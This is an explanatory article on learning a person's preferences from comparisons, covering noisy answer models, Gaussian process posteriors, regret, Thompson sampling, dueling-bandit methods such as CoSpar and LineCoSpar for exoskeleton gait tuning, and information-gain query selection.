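# Learning a Person's Preferences from Feedback: Regret Minimisation, Information Gain and Region-Restricted Queries

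## What is being learned, and what can the learner aim for?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants from their judgements, usually answers to "which of these two do you prefer?" It suits qualities that people can judge but cannot easily put a number on, such as how comfortable a way of walking feels or how good a written answer is. Engineers use it to tune robots and assistive devices, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. Often the program also chooses what the person tries next, and the right choice depends on what the learning is for.

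The lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that walks with a person strapped inside it, shows the difficulty because every question requires the wearer to walk. Atalante, an exoskeleton built by Wandercraft, has twelve powered joints and can take short or long steps. No formula predicts which step length a given wearer will find comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had a program search for it with three able-bodied volunteers. The program could choose among 15 evenly spaced step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, and each volunteer completed 20 trials. After each trial, the wearer compared it with the previous one, since people had trouble keeping more than two in mind, and could also suggest a longer or shorter step. The researchers asked for comparisons because earlier studies, in fields such as web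 search and autonomous driving, had found them more reliable than numerical scores. They also recorded the wearers' energy use, but it did not indicate preference, because the exoskeleton does the walking.

Those 20 trials could serve two goals. The first is for the wearer to walk comfortably in as many trials as possible and end up with a gait they like. The second is to map accurately how the wearer feels about all 15 step lengths, including the poor ones. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) call these goals "optimization" and "understanding" in *ROIAL*, and argue that with so few trials, each goal needs its own way of choosing them. The 2019 program was built for the first goal. In simulation it learned a sharp peak around the best option and only a rough picture of the rest, as its designers intended. The second goal appeals to people who want to know why wearers prefer some gaits to others,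 or who design the next device.

Recent papers pursue both aims. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) pursues the first, finding what the user likes best, by tuning six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of comparison. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) lists both aims, reconstructing the user's preferences over all settings and finding the preferred setting for each walking speed or load. A common method for finding the preferred setting is Thompson sampling, which tries whatever is best under one randomly drawn guess at the person's preferences. To learn preferences over all settings, a program can pick the questions with the highest information gain. Li and colleagues confine these questions to a "region of interest", the gaits a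 wearer can tolerate.

### Actions, rewards and noisy answers

An action is one option the system can try or show, such as a gait, a robot's path or a written response. Four gait settings with ten values each already give 10,000 possible actions. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox that includes several of these algorithms, divides each setting into steps because people cannot easily tell very similar values apart.

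Each action a has a reward r(a), the value the person places on it. This reward is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly, so the program has to infer it from feedback. Many papers call it utility. A query is one request for feedback, most often a comparison of two actions.

A perfectly consistent person would prefer a to b whenever r(a) is larger than r(b). Real people hesitate, forget and contradict themselves, so the usual model gives only a probability for each answer:

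P(a preferred to b) = g( (r(a) − r(b)) / c )

Here g is a link function, an increasing function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The positive number c sets the amount of noise. When c is very small, the better action nearly always wins, and as c grows very large, each action's chance of winning approaches one half.

Most of the literature uses one of two curves. The logistic link is g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The normal link, also called probit, is g(x) = Φ(x), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) derives the normal link from a model of how a person answers. Each time the person judges an action, they feel its true reward plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then name whichever action felt better. The difference between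 two such errors has standard deviation √2·σ, so the formula above follows with c = √2·σ. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) explains that the same reasoning gives the logistic link if the errors come from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve.

Suppose a is better than b by 1. With c = 1, the logistic link gives a 73% chance of choosing a and the normal link gives 84%. With c = 2, the figures fall to 62% and 69%. The two links differ more on surprising answers. When b is worse by four times c, the chance of choosing b is about 1.8% under the logistic link but about 3 in 100,000 under the normal link, so one careless answer can shift the estimates a long way under the normal link. Li and colleagues use the logistic curve because a noise distribution with heavier tails worked better in practice.

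The formula contains only a difference of rewards divided by c, so every predicted answer stays the same if we add 5 to every reward, or double c and all the rewards together. Comparisons alone therefore fix neither the zero point nor the unit of the reward scale. Answers from a person who never errs reveal even less, because they show only the order of the options. Benavoli and Azzimonti point this out and therefore set the scale by hand.

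Some systems also accept "no preference" as an answer. Baek and colleagues add a threshold to the normal-link model, which makes a tie likely when two rewards are close. At their settings (noise 0.20, threshold 0.15), a person comparing two equally good actions reports a tie about 55% of the time.

Comparisons have a plain weakness, which is that a wearer can prefer one dreadful gait to another. Ordinal labels, ratings from a short ordered list such as "very bad, bad, neutral, good", help with this. The usual model for them comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*. It places thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … along the reward scale, with b₀ = −∞ and the last threshold at +∞, and gives label number j the probability

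P(label j for action a) = g( (bⱼ − r(a)) / c′ ) − g( (bⱼ₋₁ − r(a)) / c′ )

where c′ is the noise in the labels. In words, this is the chance that the reward, blurred by noise, lands between two neighbouring thresholds. Take thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the logistic link, c′ = 0.5 and an action with reward 0.5. The model then predicts "neutral" 46% of the time, "good" 27%, "bad" 22% and "very bad" 5%.

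Labels are probably noisier than comparisons, because a consistent label requires the wearer to remember everything they have tried, while a comparison involves only the last two trials. For the POLAR toolbox, Tucker and colleagues therefore recommend the highest noise setting for labels, the lowest for comparisons, and one in between for the wearer's own suggestions. They treat a suggestion as a comparison in which the wearer prefers the suggested gait, although a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then dislike it.

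### From answers to a posterior

Twenty answers are few for 15 unknown rewards and hopeless for 10,000, unless an answer about one action also bears on others. A Gaussian process makes that connection. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, here over all the reward functions the person might have. Before any feedback, the rewards of all the actions have a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero, and similar actions have strongly correlated rewards. A common choice for a single setting such as step length is

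covariance of r(a) and r(b) = v · exp( −(a − b)² / (2ℓ²) )

where v is the variance of each reward and ℓ, the length scale, controls how quickly the correlation dies away with distance. In their step-length trials Tucker and colleagues set ℓ to 3 centimetres. By this formula, neighbouring step lengths, about 7 millimetres apart, have a correlation of 0.97, and the shortest and longest have almost none. If the wearer likes 14-centimetre steps, the program will expect them to like slightly longer ones too.

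This starting distribution is the prior. Feedback turns it into the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the answers so far, through Bayes' rule:

posterior of r ∝ prior of r × probability of all the answers if r were true

One can picture thousands of curves over the range of step lengths, each a possible reward function. If the wearer prefers 14 centimetres to 10, curves that are higher at 14 gain weight and the others lose it. The change is sharp if c is small and gentle if c is large. After 20 answers, most of the weight is on curves that agree with most of those answers. These curves still differ widely at step lengths far from any the wearer has tried.

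The exact posterior is awkward to work with. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that under the normal link it is a skewed relative of the normal distribution. Most exoskeleton programs replace it with an ordinary normal distribution, using the Laplace approximation. The program finds the single most probable reward function and centres a normal distribution there, with a spread set by how steeply the probability falls away around it. Chu and Ghahramani proved that the search for the peak is a convex problem, so the program cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The approximation loses the skew, so it only roughly describes the uncertainty about an action that has lost its only comparison, which may be slightly worse than its rival or much worse.

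What comes out is easy to use: a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation for each action, plus the covariances between actions. With the normal link these also yield a prediction for any comparison the person has not yet made:

P(a preferred to b, given the feedback) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(c² + variance of r(a) − r(b)) )

The more uncertain the two rewards are, the closer the prediction is to one half. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of actions in the calculation, so for large problems Li and colleagues compute the posterior over a new random subset of actions at each step.

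### Two kinds of regret

The first aim needs a measure of how much the person loses while the program learns. Write r_best for the highest reward of any available action and aₜ for the action in trial t. Then

cumulative regret after T trials = Σ ( r_best − r(aₜ) ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Every poor trial adds to the total, whatever the program learned from it. Simple regret ignores the journey and looks only at the action â that the program recommends when learning ends:

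simple regret = r_best − r(â)

The recommendation is normally the action with the highest posterior mean. In the POLAR simulations, the same quantity is called "optimal action error".

Cumulative regret and simple regret can differ widely. Suppose ten of a wearer's 20 trials each fall short of the best gait by 2, the other ten use the best gait, and the program recommends it at the end. Cumulative regret is 20 and simple regret is zero. Most people would accept that trade-off in a one-hour fitting that sets up a device for years of use. It seems worse for someone in pain, or for a product whose users leave after two bad experiences.

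Nobody can compute either regret during a real trial, because the true rewards are hidden. Researchers compute them in simulations, where they write the reward function themselves. With people, they use substitutes. For example, Tucker and colleagues asked their volunteers to rank three gaits blind after the 20 trials.

Comparisons complicate regret further, because a query may present two new actions at once. In this setting, called a dueling bandit, the learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes three ways to calculate regret. The usual one averages the shortfalls of the two actions, "strong" regret counts only the worse action, and "weak" regret counts only the better. The survey measures each shortfall as the probability that the best action would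 beat the chosen one, minus one half, so it needs no reward scale. An exoskeleton that compares each gait with the previous one adds only one new gait per query, so the plain sum above is enough.

The same survey contrasts regret minimisation with "pure exploration", where the learner only has to find the right answer in as few comparisons as possible. Under that goal, comparing two very unpleasant gaits is no worse than comparing two pleasant ones.

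*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and some earlier papers use "regret" in a different sense, for a model of how people form preferences.

### Entropy and information gain

The second aim needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is entropy. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

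with the result in bits. An answer that could go either way with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit. If one answer has a 90% chance, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if the answer is certain it is zero. Rewards vary continuously, so for them an integral replaces the sum, but the idea carries over: halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers its entropy by exactly 1 bit.

Information gain is the amount by which a query should reduce the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the answers the person might give. With D for the feedback so far and y for the coming answer,

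information gain = H(r given D) − expected value of H(r given D and y)

Statisticians also call this the mutual information between r and y. Chu and Ghahramani suggested it in 2005 as a way to choose comparisons, and left it for future work. One obstacle is that r is an entire function, whose entropy is hard to handle. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, worked instead with the entropy of the answer, which for a comparison has only two possible values:

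information gain = H(y given D) − expected value of H(y given r)

The two expressions are equal. In the second expression, the first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the person's rewards exactly. A comparison can provide at most 1 bit of information, and a label from a list of five can provide at most 2.3 bits, though noise keeps both below those limits. Neither expression includes a term for showing the person a good action.

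### Four gaits

A small invented example lets the reader compare the methods by arithmetic. A wearer has given some feedback, and the program's posterior covers four gaits. Each gait's reward has a normal distribution, independent of the other three.

| Gait | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Range holding 95% of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
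| C | −0.2 | 1.0 | −2.2 to 1.8 |
| D | −2.0 | 2.0 | −5.9 to 1.9 |

The program has a firm estimate of gait A. B looks almost as good on average, but could be clearly better or worse. C is probably mediocre. D is probably awful, but the program has so little evidence about it that it could still be the best of the four. Treating the gaits as independent is a simplification, since a real Gaussian process would correlate the estimates for similar gaits. The wearer tried A last, so they will compare the next new gait with A.

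## How does Thompson sampling choose actions when the feedback is a comparison?

CoSpar, the program that searched for comfortable step lengths in 2019, uses Thompson sampling, as does LineCoSpar, its successor for larger sets of gaits. Tucker and colleagues list both as methods for regret minimisation in the POLAR toolbox. William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for medical trials in which doctors have two treatments and want to help as many patients as possible while finding out which treatment works better. Researchers mostly ignored the idea for decades, but Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn have since used it to choose advertisements and run experiments on their websites.

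### One draw, one action

Thompson sampling repeats three steps:

1. Draw one reward function at random from the posterior.
2. Try the action that has the highest reward under that function.
3. Update the posterior with the feedback.

Each draw is a set of four numbers, one for each gait. One draw might give A 1.1, B 0.5, C 0.2 and D −3.1, so the wearer walks with gait A. The next might give A 0.9, B 1.6, C −1.0 and D 0.4, so they walk with B. Over many draws from the same posterior, A has the highest number about 47% of the time, B 39%, C 9% and D 5%.

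These figures are also the posterior probabilities that each gait really is the best. The posterior describes where the true reward function might lie, and the draw comes from that same distribution. Any statement about the draw, such as "B has the highest reward", therefore has the same probability as that statement about the wearer:

P(the program tries a) = P(a has the highest reward, given the feedback so far)

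For this reason Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls the method probability matching. The program does not need to calculate the probabilities, because a single draw is enough to pick an action.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares the method with simpler ones on three actions that either succeed or fail. Action 1 has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts, action 2 in 400 of 1,000, and action 3 in two of five. A greedy program, which always takes the action with the highest estimated success rate, would probably keep choosing action 1 and never find out whether action 3 is better. A program that occasionally picks at random would test action 2 as often as action 3, although action 2 is almost certainly worse than action 1. Thompson sampling picks action 1 with probability 0.82, action 3 with probability 0.18, and action 2 practically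 never.

Exploring lowers the immediate expected reward. In the four-gait example, always choosing A gives an expected reward of 1.0 per trial, while Thompson sampling gives about 0.7. Half of the difference comes from gait D, which the program tries one time in twenty and which is worse than A by 3 on average. The loss is worthwhile if B, C or D turns out to be better and enough trials remain to benefit. However, the three steps don't depend on how many trials remain, so the program explores as much on the last trial of a fitting as it would with a hundred left.

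Nobody seems to have derived Thompson sampling by solving for the lowest possible regret. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls it a heuristic and argues that earlier theory proved it performs well without explaining what it optimises.

### Self-Sparring

A comparison needs two actions. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the person has to experience both, so both can add to the regret, but the answer depends only on the difference between them. Once the program has found the best action, it can keep regret at zero by offering that action twice, but the person's answer then carries no information.

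*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) proposes Sparring, which chooses the pair by running two separate learning programs. One picks the left-hand action, the other picks the right-hand action, and each receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Self-Sparring, introduced in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017), replaces the two programs with one that plays against itself. It draws two or more reward functions independently from a single posterior and finds the best action under each. The person then compares those actions, and the program updates the posterior with the answers.

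In the simplest version, the program treats the actions as unrelated and counts the wins and losses for each. An action with S wins and F losses gets a random score from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as the counts grow. The program picks the action with the highest score as the first action, then draws new scores and picks the second the same way.

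Sui and colleagues proved that this version eventually finds the best action, under an assumption they call approximate linearity. Write margin(x, y) for the probability that x beats y, minus one half. For any three actions x, y and z, from best to worst, there must be a fixed positive number γ such that

margin(x, z) − margin(y, z) ≥ γ · margin(x, y)

The condition requires that if x is better than y, x must also do noticeably better than y against a weaker action z. With the logistic link, noise 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z, x beats z 88% of the time and y beats z 73% of the time. The difference is 0.15 and margin(x, y) is 0.23, so the condition holds for γ up to 0.65. With rewards of 6, 5 and 0, both x and y beat z more than 99% of the time, and γ can be no larger than about 0.02. Any continuous, increasing link satisfies the condition for some γ as long as the rewards are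 bounded, but a tiny γ means that many comparisons provide very little information.

Under this assumption, the probability that the program picks the best action tends to 1 as the number of trials grows. Suppose there are two gaits, A and B, and the program has settled on B although A is better. Nearly all of A's comparisons would then be against B, and A would win more than half of them. B would mostly be compared with itself, so its win rate would stay near one half. A's win rate would overtake it, and the program would eventually switch to A. The program would also keep trying A occasionally, because an action with few comparisons has a wide distribution and sometimes gets a high score.

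Sui and colleagues also bound the regret. After enough rounds, it is O(K log T / Δ), or at most a constant times K log T / Δ, where K is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the margin between the best action and the runner-up. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of rounds needed before the bound holds depends on the problem, and they did not calculate it. They also had no proof for the version that uses a Gaussian process to connect similar actions, which is the version an exoskeleton needs.

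Another reason for caution is that each action's chance of winning depends on its opponent, and the opponents change as the program learns. Zimmert and Seldin, in *Tsallis-INF* (2018), ran standard Thompson sampling in shifting conditions like those each side of Sparring faces. The algorithm's regret could grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, so they judged it unsuitable for Sparring. This does not contradict the proof for Self-Sparring, which relies on the opponents eventually settling down, but it suggests that settling could take a long time.

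Novoseller and colleagues later extended Self-Sparring to sequences of actions, such as a robot's path. They proved that the average regret tends to zero if the probability of preferring one path to another rises linearly with its advantage in reward. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) adds an exploration term to the sampling rule. For rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, it proves a regret of O(d√T), which is close to the best possible.

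### When both draws agree

If a program draws twice from the four-gait posterior, it can easily pick the same gait both times. The chance is

0.47² + 0.39² + 0.09² + 0.05² ≈ 0.38

Most of this comes from comparing A with itself (22%) and B with itself (15%). A gait has the same reward as itself, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer whatever the wearer's true rewards are. After the wearer walks twice, their answer leaves the posterior unchanged.

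The repeat adds less regret than it might seem, since the wearer spent both walks on a gait that is probably good. Repeats also become more frequent as the posterior narrows, which is how the program stops exploring. But here there is still a 39% chance that B is the best gait, and comparing it with A would help to determine whether it is.

One remedy is to require the second candidate to differ from the first. Top-two Thompson sampling, from *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), picks a first candidate in the usual way and tests it with a set probability, often one half. Otherwise it keeps drawing until a different action ranks highest, and tests that one. If the first candidate is A, the alternative is B 74% of the time. The method was designed to find the best action, and with the usual setting it still uses about half its trials on other actions after finding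 the best one. That suits a short search followed by long use, but it keeps adding to cumulative regret.

### Double Thompson Sampling

The four-gait example so far assumes that each gait has a reward. But a person may usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of rewards can produce such a cycle. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, therefore use a preference matrix instead of rewards. For every pair of actions i and j, the matrix gives the probability pᵢⱼ that the person prefers i to j.

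Without rewards, "the best action" needs a new definition. In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. If the person does have a reward for each action and one action has the highest reward, that action is the Condorcet winner. If the preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner. Wu and Liu then aim for a Copeland winner, an action that beats the largest number of other actions. At least one Copeland winner always exists.

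The program counts how often each action has beaten each other action, and gives each pair its own Beta distribution. If A has beaten B in three of four comparisons, the distribution for that pair is Beta(4, 2), and a draw from it favours A 81% of the time. Each round then goes as follows:

1. For every pair, the program works out a plausible range for the true probability. It keeps only the actions that would beat the most others if every range turned out in their favour.
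2. It draws a probability for every pair and counts how many opponents each action beats in this imagined tournament. The remaining action with the most wins becomes the first candidate.
3. It draws new probabilities for every other action against the first candidate, and gives the first candidate exactly one half against itself. The highest number decides the second candidate, leaving out any action that already beats the first candidate beyond reasonable doubt.
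4. The person compares the two, and the program updates the count for that pair.

The program compares the first candidate with itself only when every newly sampled probability that another option beats it is below one half. This happens often once the program has good evidence that the candidate beats every other option, and rarely before then.

Wu and Liu give an example of why the plausible ranges are necessary. Suppose action 1 beats every other action, but only 50.1% of the time, while action 2 loses narrowly to action 1 and beats all the rest every time. In the imagined tournaments, action 1 wins roughly half its matches and action 2 wins nearly all of its own, so without the ranges the program could choose action 2 as its first candidate for a very long time. With the ranges, repeated comparisons between the two eventually rule out action 2. Such eliminations were rare in their experiments.

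They prove that the regret is O(K² log T), provided that no two actions are exactly tied. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so this bound allows each pair a number of poor comparisons proportional to log T. If there is a Condorcet winner, and a further condition rules out certain ties among the other actions, the bound improves to O(K log T + K² log log T). It then allows about log T comparisons only for pairs that include the winner and pairs that match a losing action with the opponent that beats it most often. For all other pairs it allows about log log T, which grows very slowly, from 2.6 after a million rounds to 3.0 after a billion.

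*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) still counted this among the bounds that do not match the known lower bound for Condorcet winners. That lower bound sums log T / Δᵢ over the losing actions, where Δᵢ is the winner's margin over action i. Saha and Gaillard were the first to match it for any preference matrix with a Condorcet winner, by returning to Sparring. Their two competing programs replace Thompson sampling with the algorithm from *Tsallis-INF*, which can cope with a changing opponent.

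A better regret bound does not always mean lower regret in practice. Sui and colleagues simulated 16 actions over 20,000 rounds and found that Double Thompson Sampling usually had the lowest regret of the methods they tried, but results varied so much between runs that they considered the leading methods comparable. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) later used the same name for a simpler rule, which it applies to language models. This rule draws two actions independently, each with the probability that it is the best, much as Self-Sparring does.

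Estimating every pair separately is impractical for an exoskeleton, because 15 step lengths make 105 pairs and a wearer who completes 20 trials cannot compare each pair even once. CoSpar therefore keeps the rewards and the Gaussian process, and builds on Self-Sparring.

### CoSpar

CoSpar needs a list of actions, the prior, and three settings: the number n of new actions in each round, the number b of earlier trials the wearer can remember, and a weight β for the wearer's suggestions. Tucker and colleagues set out the algorithm in these steps:

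1. Start with an empty list of preferences. The posterior is the prior.
2. Draw n reward functions independently from the posterior, and for each one select the action with the highest reward.
3. Have the wearer try the n selected actions.
4. Ask the wearer to compare each of them with the others and with the last b actions from earlier rounds. Add every stated preference to the list. If the wearer has no preference between two actions, add nothing.
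5. For each action, let the wearer suggest an improvement, such as a longer step. Add it to the list as a preference for the suggested action over the one they tried, with weight β.
6. Recompute the posterior from the whole list with the Laplace approximation, and return to step 2.

With n = 2, b = 0 and no suggestions, this method is Self-Sparring with a Gaussian process. The weight β adjusts the noise in the answer model, so a low β makes the program treat a suggestion as less reliable than a comparison.

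The buffer of b remembered trials lets the method get more comparisons from the same number of trials. With n = 2 and b = 0, the wearer has to try two new gaits for each comparison. With n = b = 1, they try one new gait and say whether they liked it more or less than the last one, so every trial after the first gives a comparison.

In the four-gait example, suppose the wearer has just tried A. The program makes one draw, and with probability 0.47 it selects A again, in which case the comparison gives no information. Two fresh draws match less often, 38% of the time, but they require two walks instead of one. Comparing with the previous gait therefore gives a useful answer on 53% of walks, compared with 31% for fresh pairs. Over a whole session, the previous gait will not always be A. If the posterior stayed the same for 20 trials, fresh pairs would give ten answers, about six of them useful,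 and comparisons with the previous trial would give 19, about 12 of them useful.

A longer memory would help more. If the wearer could clearly remember both A and B, any new trial would differ from at least one of them, so no trial would be wasted. Tucker and colleagues expected the fastest learning with n = 1 and b as large as the wearer's memory allows, but they used b = 1 in their exoskeleton experiments.

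The experiments tested the settings on 100 artificial reward functions, with 150 trials for each. The setting n = 2, b = 0 learned slowest. It collects only 75 comparisons in 150 trials, while n = 3, b = 0 and n = 1, b = 1 each collect about 150. Suggestions improved the results in every case.

The proof for Self-Sparring does not cover CoSpar, because it assumes unrelated actions, no buffer and no suggestions. It also concerns long-run behaviour. The case for CoSpar therefore has to rest on simulations and trials with wearers.

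### LineCoSpar

CoSpar keeps a posterior over every available gait at once. With m values for each of d settings there are mᵈ gaits, so six settings with ten values each give a million gaits and a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, found that CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five or more.

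LineCoSpar considers only a few gaits in each round. It takes the gait with the highest posterior mean and draws a straight line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line changes several settings together, so steps could become both longer and quicker, for example. The program places evenly spaced points along the line and adds every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested. It computes the posterior for these gaits alone and samples one reward function from it. The wearer tries the gait with the highest reward under that function, compares it with the previous gait, and may suggest a change. In the next round, the program draws a new line through the gait that now has the highest posterior mean.

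In round t there are at most m + 2(t − 1) gaits to consider, because each earlier round adds at most one tried gait and one suggestion. With ten points on the line, the limit in round 20 is 48 gaits, however many settings the exoskeleton has.

The program loses no feedback by leaving out the other gaits, because all the answers concern gaits that the wearer has tried or suggested, and those always stay in the calculation. But it has fewer gaits to choose from. LineCoSpar selects a gait with the probability that it is the best of the 48, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would consider all million. A very comfortable gait far from the current favourite can't be selected until a line passes near it. Every line runs through the current favourite, so the search stays centred on gaits the wearer already seems to like. This helps to keep the walking comfortable, but the program learns little about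 the other gaits.

CoSpar and LineCoSpar can only choose from a library of gaits that engineers have computed in advance. LineCoSparNLP, a later version described in *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (2020), removes this restriction by computing gaits during the search. A person watches the two-legged robot walk and judges the gaits.

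## How does information gain choose questions?

With information gain, the program estimates how much it would learn from each possible question and asks the most informative one. Thompson sampling instead tries an action because it may be the best one, and any information gained is a by-product. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) traces the information-gain rule to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1955 that researchers should always run the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information.

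### The program's uncertainty and the person's

Houlsby and colleagues calculate information gain from the entropy of the answer y instead of the entropy of the reward function r. Their formula follows from splitting the joint uncertainty about r and y in two ways:

H(r and y) = H(r) + H(y given r)

H(r and y) = H(y) + H(r given y)

Each "given" term is an average over the possible values of whatever follows the word. Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

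H(r) − H(r given y) = H(y) − H(y given r)

The left-hand side is the information gain, and the right-hand side is their formula.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues applied this formula to robots that learn from comparisons in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and they interpret the second as the person's uncertainty when answering, averaged over the reward functions the person might have. With the logistic link and c = 1, a person who values two options equally has 1 bit of uncertainty. This falls to 0.84 bits if one option is better by 1, and to 0.28 bits if it is better by 3.

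A question therefore scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person would give it without hesitation. Bıyık and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In question A, both options are equally good under every candidate reward function, so each answer has a 50% chance and the person is as unsure as the program. Both uncertainties are 1 bit, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In question B, half of the candidate reward functions strongly favour the left option and the other half strongly favour the right. The program's uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the person is certain either way, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Information gain favours easy questions without a separate term for ease, because hesitant answers carry little information.

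### Choosing among the four gaits

In the four-gait example, the wearer has just tried A and will compare the next gait with it. The table shows the expected information gain, in bits, for each choice of next gait, using the logistic link with c = 1.

| Next gait | Chance that the wearer prefers it to A | Program's uncertainty | Wearer's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
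| A again | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 48% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| C | 27% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| D | 13% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

(The entropies come from a standard approximation. Exact integration gives gains of 0.06, 0.11 and 0.18 bits, in the same order.)

The program can barely predict whether the wearer will prefer B to A, but the two gaits are probably so close that the wearer would struggle to choose too. The wearer could judge D much more easily. D will probably lose, which would only lower its estimated reward from −2.0 to about −2.4. But it has a 13% chance of winning, and a win would raise the estimate to about 0.4. D is the most informative choice because the answer could correct the estimate by so much.

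So information gain picks D, the gait with the lowest expected reward, which Thompson sampling would rarely try. This is why ROIAL confines its questions to gaits that the wearer can probably tolerate.

One may also doubt that D is easy to compare with A. Under the usual answer model, a larger difference in reward always makes the choice easier. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options are too different to compare meaningfully. Their model represents the person's ideal option as a point in a space of options, and judgements become noisier with distance from that point. Maximising information gain then selects pairs on either side of the current best estimate of the ideal. The two options differ in the direction where the estimate is least certain, and they are a moderate distance apart.

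### Estimating the gain from samples

A program rarely has a formula for the posterior that it can integrate exactly. Bıyık and colleagues instead draw M reward functions from it, 100 in their experiments, and replace each average over the posterior with an average over the sample:

information gain ≈ (1/M) Σ P(y given r) · log₂( P(y given r) / P̄(y) )

The sum runs over every sampled reward function r and every possible answer y, and P̄(y) is the average of P(y given r) over the sample. As M grows, the estimate approaches the true value.

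Suppose the program has drawn four reward functions, and under them the person would choose the left-hand option with probability 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. The average probability is 55%, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The four individual entropies average 0.70 bits, so the question's information gain is the difference, 0.29 bits. Another question might have probabilities of 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. Its answer is about as uncertain, but its information gain is only 0.01 bits because the four reward functions give similar probabilities.

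The program repeats this calculation for each candidate question and asks the one with the highest score. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call information gain the state of the art for reward functions with few parameters. It is harder to use with neural networks, which have so many parameters that sampling from their posterior takes too much computation. Zhou and Biyik restrict the posterior to a small number of directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and turn each sample into a complete network. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and it ran much faster.

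The scores can only be as good as the posterior used to compute them. If the posterior gives high probability to something false, the answer to the question that would correct it looks predictable, so that question gets a low score. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that start from a person's demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may pay attention to the laptop on the table and forget about the distance to the people nearby. The robot then starts with a misleading belief about that distance and spends its early questions correcting it. Merker and colleagues detect the neglected features and make the robot's starting belief about them flat, so information gain automatically favours questions about those features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

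### Volume removal

Before 2019, many robot-learning systems chose questions by another rule, maximum volume removal. Picture the program's belief as a quantity of sand spread over the possible reward functions, 1 kilogram in all. When an answer y arrives, the program multiplies the sand on each reward function by P(y given r), which removes most of it from functions that made the answer unlikely. Volume removal picks the question that should remove the most sand. An answer with average probability P̄(y) leaves P̄(y) kilograms behind, so the expected amount removed is

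Σ P̄(y) · (1 − P̄(y)) = 1 − Σ P̄(y)²

This rule works well if people never make mistakes. Each answer then rules out some reward functions completely, and the best question removes half of the probability whatever the answer. But Bıyık and colleagues prove that the rule has a serious flaw when answers are noisy: a useless question can attain the maximum. For two options chosen with average probabilities p and 1 − p, the amount removed is 2p(1 − p), which is largest, at one half, when p = 1/2. If the robot shows the same option twice, every reward function gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so the question attains this maximum. The same argument works for K identical options, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K.

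Half the sand disappears, but it does so evenly, so scaling the remainder back up to 1 kilogram gives the program exactly the belief it started with. Of the two entropies, volume removal measures only the program's uncertainty, not the person's, so it doesn't distinguish question A from question B.

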